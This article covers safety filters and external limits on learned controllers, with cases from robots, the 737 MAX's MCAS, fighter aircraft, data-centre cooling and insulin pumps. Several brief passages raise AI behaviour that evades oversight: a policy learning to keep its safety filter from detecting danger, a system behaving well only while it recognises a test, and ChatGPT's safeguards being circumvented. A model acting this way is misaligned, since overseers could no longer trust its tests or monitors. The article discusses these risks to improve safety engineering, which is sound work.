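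Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, tested a learned filter in a contest between two simulated four-legged robots. Each robot tried to reach the opposite end of a small field and lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers trained the filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with this filter in place and compared it with policies from four other methods, each tested with and without the same filter added after training.

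The policy trained with the filter won 76.5 per cent of its games and avoided violations in 90 per cent. Adding the filter to the other policies after training raised their violation-free share by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. Because those policies had been trained without the filter, they kept producing unsafe actions and the filter kept interrupting them. In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training reduced one method's win rate from 68.1 to 46.0 per cent without making its games any safer.

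The policy trained with the filter was about as safe as the best of the policies that received it later, so there is no sign that training with an imperfect filter taught the policy to exploit the filter's errors. But a violation lost the game, so the reward discouraged such exploitation. A policy that gained from violations might have behaved differently. Violations still occurred in 10 per cent of games, so a filter trained against an adversary is not a proven limit. On a real robot with a human opponent, the policy completed 17 of 20 rounds safely.

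### Policies that depend on the filter

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured how much a policy comes to rely on its filter. They had a simulated robot drive between obstacles to a goal in 1,000 random layouts. The table shows how often it reached the goal.

| Training method | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
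| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with it did worse than a policy trained without any protection, probably because the filter had prevented collisions that the policy could have learned from. The safety reward mostly solved this problem by penalising proposals that broke the safety rule, with larger penalties the further the filter had to change them.

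*Learning When to Act* (2026) studies controllers that decide both what to command and how long to wait before the next command. Their dependence on the safety layer is partly useful. Policies without the layer needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps as policies with it, because the layer made it possible to risk longer waits. But when the researchers fixed the waiting time for a pendulum in advance, the layer intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps, so a conventional controller was in effect controlling the pendulum. The whole system can therefore perform well even when the learned component contributes almost nothing.

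If an engineer has proved that the filter works for all outputs and has shown that it is always available, a policy that depends on the filter will at worst perform less well than it could. But if the filter is a trained network, or could lose its sensor, the policy will fail just when the filter does. The engineer should therefore test the component in simulation with the filter off, even if the real machine will never run that way.

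Penalising interventions reduces the policy's dependence on the filter, but it also rewards the policy for not triggering the filter, whether by acting safely or by keeping the filter from detecting danger. *FAITH* (2026) avoids this incentive by leaving safety out of the task reward, so the policy adapts to interventions only through their effect on the task. However, a policy trained this way may keep proposing unsafe actions if the corrections don't reduce its task reward. A designer who does penalise interventions should measure safety with a sensor that the filter does not use, and compare its record with the filter's.

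### An adversarial test procedure

The most direct test of a limit is to replace the trained policy with one trained to cause harm. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) shows that such a policy can be trained on real hardware. A trained policy controlled a robot arm from camera images, and a second network learned to disturb it through reinforcement learning directly on the robot. This adversary could shift each commanded movement by at most 7 mm along each axis. It could also turn the hand by up to 0.9 degrees per axis while the robot stacked a cube, or 1.6 degrees about one axis while it hung up a roll of tape. A hyperbolic tangent bounded the adversary's output, and a clip kept the combined command within the robot's safety limits.

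The purpose there was to find the moments in a task when small errors matter most, but the same arrangement can test a safety limit. The tester first freezes everything around the learned component: the inputs, the output channel, the clip, the rate limit, the timers, the monitor and the fallback. The adversary then replaces the policy and gets no other access to the machine. It may receive more information than the real component does, such as the exact state of the plant, because that makes the test stricter.

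Next, the tester decides what counts as harm and measures it independently of the monitor. If the only reward is the distance to the edge of the safe set, the search is limited to hazards already in the specification. The tester should therefore use separate adversaries to look for other kinds of harm, such as motor heating, wear, wasted fuel or acceleration that would frighten a passenger. The reward should rise gradually as harm gets closer, because a search rewarded only for crashes may never find one.

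Using more than one kind of adversary helps. A simple rule takes little effort and can be strong, like Kim and colleagues' policy of always pushing in the direction of the disturbance. For a linear plant, the tester can calculate the worst input exactly and check whether the trained adversary comes close to it. If it does not, the search is too weak to reveal much about the parts of the machine for which no formula exists.

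The tester then retrains the adversary for each new delay or model error. An attack that worked with one delay may be harmless with another, so replaying it would make the machine look safer than it is. The tested range should start with the values that the proof assumes and extend beyond what the engineer expects in service, to find how much margin there is before the limit fails. The quadcopter passed at a delay of 60 ms and failed at 100 ms, so a useful test would include several delays in between.

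During every run, the tester logs how often the output reaches its cap, how often the filter or fallback intervenes, and how close the plant comes to the edge of the certified set. If the adversary causes harm while the plant is inside the certified set, this suggests that the specification is incomplete. If the plant leaves the set although every output obeyed the limit, the plant model or the implementation is probably wrong. If the adversary causes no harm and the limit rarely restricts its output, the adversary may be too weak, or something else may be protecting the plant.

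If an adversary fails to cause harm with the limit on, the tester can repeat the test in simulation with the limit off. If the adversary still cannot cause harm, the test provides no evidence about the limit. The tester can also deliberately introduce a gap, for example by removing one hazard from the monitor's list, and check that the search finds it.

Finally, the tester chooses a stopping rule before starting. The rule might require 20 independent training runs for each condition, each continuing until the adversary has stopped improving for a set time. Without a rule, a team under pressure can stop at the first reassuring result. If a run reveals a gap, the engineer repairs it and restarts the count, since the repair may have opened another gap.

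If a machine is too dangerous for an adversary to learn on, the tester can train the adversary in a detailed simulator and replay the worst sequences on the hardware at reduced speed or power. This is a weaker test than training on the machine, because the adversary can exploit only weaknesses that the simulator reproduces.

### What a failed search shows

A harmful sequence that also works on the real machine proves that a gap exists, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that there is none. If 20 independent runs all fail, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that this training method would succeed in fewer than about 14 per cent of further runs under the same conditions. That figure doesn't measure how likely the machine is to have a gap, and a better method, a longer run or a different reward might find one at the first attempt.

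The tester also cannot treat the runs as a random sample of behaviours and calculate a failure rate from them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods on a scale from 0 to 10. Automated attacks on a system are at level 4, or level 5 if the tool also examines the system's internal states. They consider guarantees strong from level 8, where the tester can calculate how much of the space of possibilities the search has not yet covered. They also note that users circumvented ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of prior evaluation.

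The adversarial test has one advantage over watching the trained policy: it replaces that policy, so the result does not depend on how the policy behaves during the test. This matters because, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, experiments can hardly rule out that a system recognises a test and behaves well only while it lasts.

A search that finds no exploit is most valuable alongside an all-outputs proof. The proof covers every output sequence within the model, so the search can concentrate on the proof's assumptions about the plant, the sensors and the timing. Without a proof, the search has to cover the whole space of sequences and will leave almost all of it unexamined. Either way, the result is out of date once someone changes the interface, the plant or the monitor. It also becomes weaker evidence, if there is no proof, when someone retrains the component with a much stronger method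 than the tester used.

### Does the component's objective still matter?

Some engineers argue that a narrow output makes the component's objective irrelevant. If a proof shows that no sequence of pushes below 7.8 N can break the crane arm, it does not matter whether the network is well trained, badly trained or under an attacker's control. Guaranteed safe AI relies on the same reasoning, and Dalrymple and colleagues write that the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the network. They also consider safety specifications routine in automatic controller design, where requirements such as "stay within this region" are easy to write down.

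One objection is that limits only move the problem into the specification, because someone still has to list every hazard and an optimising component will exploit whatever the list omits. The theorem of Oh and colleagues supports this objection, because training under a perfect filter still finds the highest-scoring behaviour that the list allows. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This makes the assumptions easier to criticise, but they can still be wrong.

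The first argument is correct for each hazard that the proof covers, and the second is correct for everything else. Moving the problem from the network to the specification is worthwhile if the specification is easier to check. It usually is for a pump or a lift, where most serious harm passes through a few measurable quantities such as pressure, speed and position. This is less true when the output acts through people. A component that sets an electricity price within a fixed band also outputs only one number, but no plant model reliably predicts how millions of customers will respond to every sequence of prices. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that engineers may be unable to write accurate models by hand for systems that interact directly with people or the economy.

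The component's objective determines which of the permitted behaviours occur, so it matters how much a limit allows. A least-restrictive filter allows everything that the specification does not forbid. The quadcopter's common certificate allows much less, because every permitted setting brings the aircraft back to its target. An engineer who suspects that the list of hazards is incomplete can therefore choose a tighter limit than the known hazards require, although this reduces performance somewhat.

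The engineer can also reduce the incentive to exploit gaps during training. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifications that a system can satisfy completely, leaving nothing further to optimise. For a learned damper on the crane arm, the reward could stop rising once the sway is below 2 mm. A risky sequence that reduced the sway to 1 mm would then earn no extra reward.

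## How limits have worked in aircraft, industrial plant and medical devices

The best-documented failure of a limited controller is that of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a fixed rule in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control software that did not use machine learning. MCAS could push the airliner's nose down by a capped amount each time it activated. It played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Investigators published in detail how Boeing chose the cap, how it reset and how repeated activations made it ineffective. Developers of learned controllers report fewer failures, but they have also published much less about the limits on those controllers.

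### How MCAS gained authority

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the engines tend to pitch the nose up further. The control column then gets lighter as the pilot pulls, although the rules require a steady resistance. MCAS compensated by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise and lower the nose with the elevators, hinged surfaces on the stabiliser's rear edge. They use electric trim switches to turn the stabiliser itself, so that they don't have to keep a steady force on the column. A stabiliser that has turned too far can overpower the elevators.

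MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX could only move the stabiliser. It activated only if the pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted and an angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft, the original design also required a high g-force and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found poor handling near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. The limit at high speed rose only slightly, to 0.65 degrees.

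The increase in degrees exaggerates the change in effect. The *737 RTS Summary* (2022) from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains that the stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so it has to turn further to do the same work. Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It kept this rating after the redesign because it considered the high-speed case the worst, and that case had hardly changed. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, is inconsistent about the tests behind this decision. It states in one passage that pilots tried the full low-speed movement in a simulator and rated it "minor", and in another that Boeing never simulated it.

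Because the rating was "major", Boeing did not do two studies that a more severe rating would have required. One was a failure modes and effects analysis, which examines what happens when each component fails. The other was a fault tree, which traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. KNKT writes that the first study could have exposed the danger of relying on a single sensor.

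### How the limit reset

Pilots could stop MCAS at any time with the trim switches, but this also reset it. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS could command another full movement if the angle of attack still read too high. Each movement started from the stabiliser's current position. Boeing assumed that pilots would always hold the switches long enough to fully reverse the previous movement.

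The stabiliser turned at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full low-speed movement of 2.5 degrees took about 9.3 seconds. If the pilot only tapped the switch after each movement, MCAS could repeat it roughly every 14 seconds, an average of 0.18 degrees per second. The cap on each activation therefore slowed a runaway stabiliser by only about a third. On the Lion Air flight, the pilots' corrections mostly brought the stabiliser back to more than 5 units on the trim scale, where one unit is one degree and 0 is fully nose-down. Two full movements from 5 units would have brought it to 0.

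Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activation and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to correct each movement. The House Transportation Committee lists several warnings from inside the company. In a 2012 simulator test, a pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation found the result "catastrophic". In December 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016, a test pilot noticed MCAS working against his trim inputs, and an engineer described this as "ratchiness". A colleague replied that it was probably not a safety issue, except that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Two days later, attendees at a review meeting concluded that false sensor readings did not require a redesign.

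Boeing had already built a more cautious version for the KC-46 military tanker. That version could move the stabiliser only once per activation, used at least two sensors and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the column.

### The accidents

On the Lion Air flight, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS activated once the crew retracted the flaps. KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 manual nose-up corrections in the last six and a half minutes. Twenty-six commands at the low-speed cap would have totalled 65 degrees, almost four times the stabiliser's entire range, without any single command exceeding its limit.

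For most of that time, the captain's corrections kept the aircraft close to level. About a minute before the end he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter than the automatic movements, and the stabiliser moved in steps towards fully nose-down. The flight recorder showed a pull of 103 pounds on the column. The certification rules allow tests to require at most 75 pounds, for a short time and with both hands.

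The same aircraft had survived the same fault the day before. That crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, then cut power to the stabiliser's motor with two cockpit switches. The switches were an effective external limit, but only if the pilots diagnosed the fault, and the manuals did not mention MCAS. The false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the column, along with airspeed and altitude alerts. Boeing had left these warnings out when it tested pilots' reactions in the simulator, and had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. When MCAS first activated on the accident flight, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds but used the trim switch only after ten.

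On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, four activations were enough for the crew to lose control. With the engines still at take-off thrust, they found it increasingly hard and finally impossible to counter the nose-down movement with either the column or the trim switches, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

### The redesigned limits

The redesign replaced the cap on each activation with several limits that do not reset so easily.

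| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as delivered | 737 MAX after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | One movement per activation | Possible 5 seconds after each use of the trim switches | Only after the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold |
| Largest nose-down movement | Small enough for pilots to counteract more easily | 2.5° per activation | 2.5° in total per high-angle event |
| Sensors | At least two | One | Two, or one if the computer detects that the other has failed |
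| Pulling back on the column | Switches MCAS off | Does not stop MCAS, and can become too weak to oppose it | Remains strong enough to control pitch |

If the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computer now disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. The software also limits the total movement MCAS can command during each high-angle event. Pilots can still interrupt a movement, but anything MCAS commands afterwards counts towards the same limit. A faulty signal that swings back and forth across the high-angle threshold could look like a series of separate events, each with its own limit. The software therefore uses the median of the two sensor readings and its own previous result, which damps such swings.

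The strongest of the new limits stops MCAS from moving the stabiliser past the point where the elevators would have too little control, however the stabiliser reached that point. This limit would hold even if the software miscounted the events. As a result, according to Boeing's *737 Updates*, MCAS will never provide more input than the pilot can counteract with the column alone. The FAA concluded that no failure of the system now requires immediate action by the pilots.

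US and Indonesian rules had always required that any failure preventing safe flight be extremely improbable, which Hobbs and colleagues put at less than one in a billion flight hours. Boeing formally met this requirement by treating the pilots as a reliable part of the control loop. A false sensor reading and a reset that let MCAS activate repeatedly were enough to turn permitted outputs into a fatal sequence, even though MCAS had no objective and did no search.

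### Neural networks and automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

NASA gave a neural network authority over a modified F-15 fighter in stages, aiming to develop a controller that could keep a damaged aircraft flyable. During flights in 2003, a network trained on wind-tunnel data ran on board, but its outputs went only to the recording equipment. A second design, which began flight tests in 2005, learned during flight and added corrections to a conventional controller's commands.

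A separate limiter let each of these corrections change freely within a narrow window, but the window could move only slowly. A correction could therefore become large gradually, as damage might require, but not suddenly. If a correction stayed at the edge of its window for too long, the system disengaged the network.

NASA engineers reported in 2007 on flights in which they froze one tail surface to simulate damage. With the network on, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch, but in roll the pilot and the aircraft tended to overcorrect for each other and oscillate. The limiter bounded the size and speed of the network's corrections, but it did not control how a pilot would react to them.

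The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, by contrast, leaves the main controller, here a human pilot, with full authority until a crash is imminent, and then takes over completely. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance it would have covered in little more than three seconds at the average speed of its fall.

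This limit suits its task well because the hazard is a single, measurable event, the terrain does not move, and one simple manoeuvre usually prevents the crash. The system would work the same way if the main controller were a neural network, but Hobbs and colleagues stress that such a safeguard should add to some existing confidence in that controller, not replace it.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory worked on a similar limit for autonomous aircraft under test, a verified watchdog that keeps the aircraft inside the test range. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* that in some situations the fallback and the main controller interfere with each other, and the aircraft makes no progress towards its goal. This problem led them to try verifying the network itself.

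### Balloons with three commands

Loon, a sister company of Google, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. The balloons had no propulsion, so they stayed near a ground station by changing altitude to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. Google and Loon trained a network to choose every few minutes among three commands: ascend, descend or stay.

In a 39-day trial over the Pacific, reported in *Nature* in 2020, balloons controlled by the network spent 79 per cent of the time within 50 km of their station, compared with 72 per cent for balloons using Loon's conventional controller.

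The list of commands is very short, but some sequences of commands are unsafe. A balloon descends by pumping in air as ballast, which drains a battery that recharges only in sunlight, and repeated climbs or descents can take it out of its safe altitude range. A simulator that Google researchers published in 2021 therefore includes rules that override the network to stop a balloon from descending too far, straining its envelope or using up the battery at night. These rules limit the balloon's state as well as single commands. Poor choices can also usually be corrected, because the balloon drifts off slowly and the network has hundreds of further decisions in which to bring it back.

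### Cooling systems and a distillation column

In 2018, Google put a learned controller in direct charge of cooling in some of its data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system discarded combinations with low confidence scores and chose the best of the rest that met safety constraints written by the data centre's operators. The local control system then checked the choice against its own constraints before carrying it out. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, and ordinary automatic rules then took over.

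Google also kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Energy savings, measured against the site's earlier performance, rose from 12 per cent at the start to about 30 per cent after some months. A similar controller later saved about 9 and 13 per cent in trials at two commercial buildings. The researchers said that keeping within constraints was one of the main difficulties.

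The local check matters most for safety because it does not depend on the network or the connection to it. Its task is easier than that of an aircraft limiter because large cooling systems warm up slowly, which gives the conventional controller time to recover.

In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a controller trained by reinforcement learning run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. The controller adjusted valves that experienced staff had set by hand because conventional automatic control could not handle the process. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller the next year and reported 40 per cent lower steam consumption than under manual control.

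Thirty-five days, though long for a trial of a learned controller, is too short to rule out rare accidents. If dangerous events occur at a constant rate, 840 hours without one shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that they occur less than once every 280 hours on average. A plant therefore still depends on its independent alarms and shutdown systems, which respond to readings such as pressure and temperature whatever the controller does.

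### A reactor controller on paper

Limits on learned controllers for nuclear reactors exist so far mainly in designs. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) outline how their company's software could be extended to control a microreactor, a small reactor that might run with few or no staff on site. They have not deployed the software on a reactor, and they describe several of the integrated mechanisms as research targets.

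In the design, learned models may only propose and rank actions, and their confidence never counts as proof of safety. Explicit rules then check every consequential action against hard physical limits and can block it. A good score on one limit cannot make up for breaking another. A validated physics model provides the final check on whether an action is acceptable, and human operators can still override.

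Most of the evidence for this division of authority comes from other applications. Grosvenor and colleagues report their strongest results in fluid simulations and in tracking objects in orbit, where an error does not immediately affect a machine. They tested their reactor application only on anomaly detection. The designers of a controller would also have to show that its checks finish in time and that it has a safe response when the rules reject every proposal.

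### Insulin dosing

An automated insulin system, or artificial pancreas, reads a glucose sensor under the skin and adjusts a pump every few minutes. Its output is a single number, the insulin dose. Clinicians normally set a maximum hourly rate and a maximum single dose in the pump. These caps restrict each dose, but insulin can still build up over several doses, so the controller also has to keep track of the insulin still in the body.

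Researchers at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to imitate a conventional insulin-dosing algorithm and reported the first trial in 2024. Fifteen people with type 1 diabetes spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel, one with the network and one with the original algorithm, in random order. Their glucose was in the target range for 86 per cent of the time with the network and 87 per cent with the original. It was too low for 2.0 per cent of the time with the network and 1.8 per cent with the original. No serious adverse events occurred with either controller. The network needed a sixth of the computation.

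Given the same inputs, the two controllers' recommendations differed on average by 0.031 units of insulin per hour, or at most about 0.7 units over a day. This small average difference does not rule out a large error in an unusual situation, such as a failing sensor. Each controller was used for only 300 hours, which, by the same calculation as for the distillation column, is too short to show that serious events happen less often than about once in 100 hours. The researchers presented the trial as a pilot study to show that the approach was feasible.

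IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for medical devices that automatically control a patient's condition, applies whether or not the controller is learned. Under the standard, the manufacturer defines a fallback mode that the device enters when automatic control can no longer continue. In this mode, insulin devices usually return to a preset delivery rate.

### What standards ask of an external limiter

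Grosvenor and colleagues compared guidance for nuclear power, aviation and space and found a common pattern: a validated reference that makes the final decision, an independent check on every consequential action, a way to handle unfamiliar inputs, a human who can override the system, and documentation of the system's whole life. They write in the abstract that official guidance "now requires this pattern", but qualify this in the body of the paper, noting that the sources include a proposed rule, concept papers, roadmaps and an unfinished process standard, which do not amount to one certification regime.

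ASTM F3269 gives an external limiter the most credit. The 2021 edition of this voluntary ASTM International standard covers aircraft with functions too complex to verify by normal means. A developer may leave such a function largely unverified if a monitor and a recovery function guard a defined boundary, as in the Simplex architecture. The developer must then develop the limiter (the monitor, the switch and the recovery function) with rigour appropriate to the hazard, and show that the recovery function takes over early enough.

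The boundary still comes from a hazard assessment. Even a flawless monitor that enforced MCAS's limit of 2.5 degrees per activation would have allowed every command on the Lion Air flight.

A limiter counts for less under European guidance, because it can supplement evidence about the network but not replace it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. Under this guidance, developers should provide evidence about the network itself, including its training data, the conditions in which it may operate and how well it performs there. If this evidence leaves too much risk, they can add further protection, such as a monitor on the network's output with a conventional backup. The second issue does not yet cover reinforcement learning, which is used to train many of the controllers that most need a limiter.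 A joint standard by the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE for developing airborne AI was still in preparation when Grosvenor and colleagues wrote in 2026.

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2024 assessment of gaps in its rules, physics-based models are expected in roles that matter for safety at nuclear plants. The assessment lists changes in the input data, opaque decisions, rare inputs and the lack of a reliable way to tell whether an output is correct as particular problems. The commission's 2026 proposed rule for microreactors anticipates autonomous operation.

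In 2024, the international bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI that covers industrial machinery in general. It contains guidance but no binding requirements. The committee began work on a series of specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to go further. The report describes a supervision function that keeps an AI component within safe limits. It also classifies uses of AI by how they influence safety, from components that make decisions within a safety function to components that cannot affect one.

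To place a learned controller in the lowest category, an engineer has to show that it is sufficiently separate from the safety function and that something else controls its behaviour. A limiter on separate hardware, with its own sensors and enough authority to overrule the network, can help show this, but a clip inside the network's own program can't.
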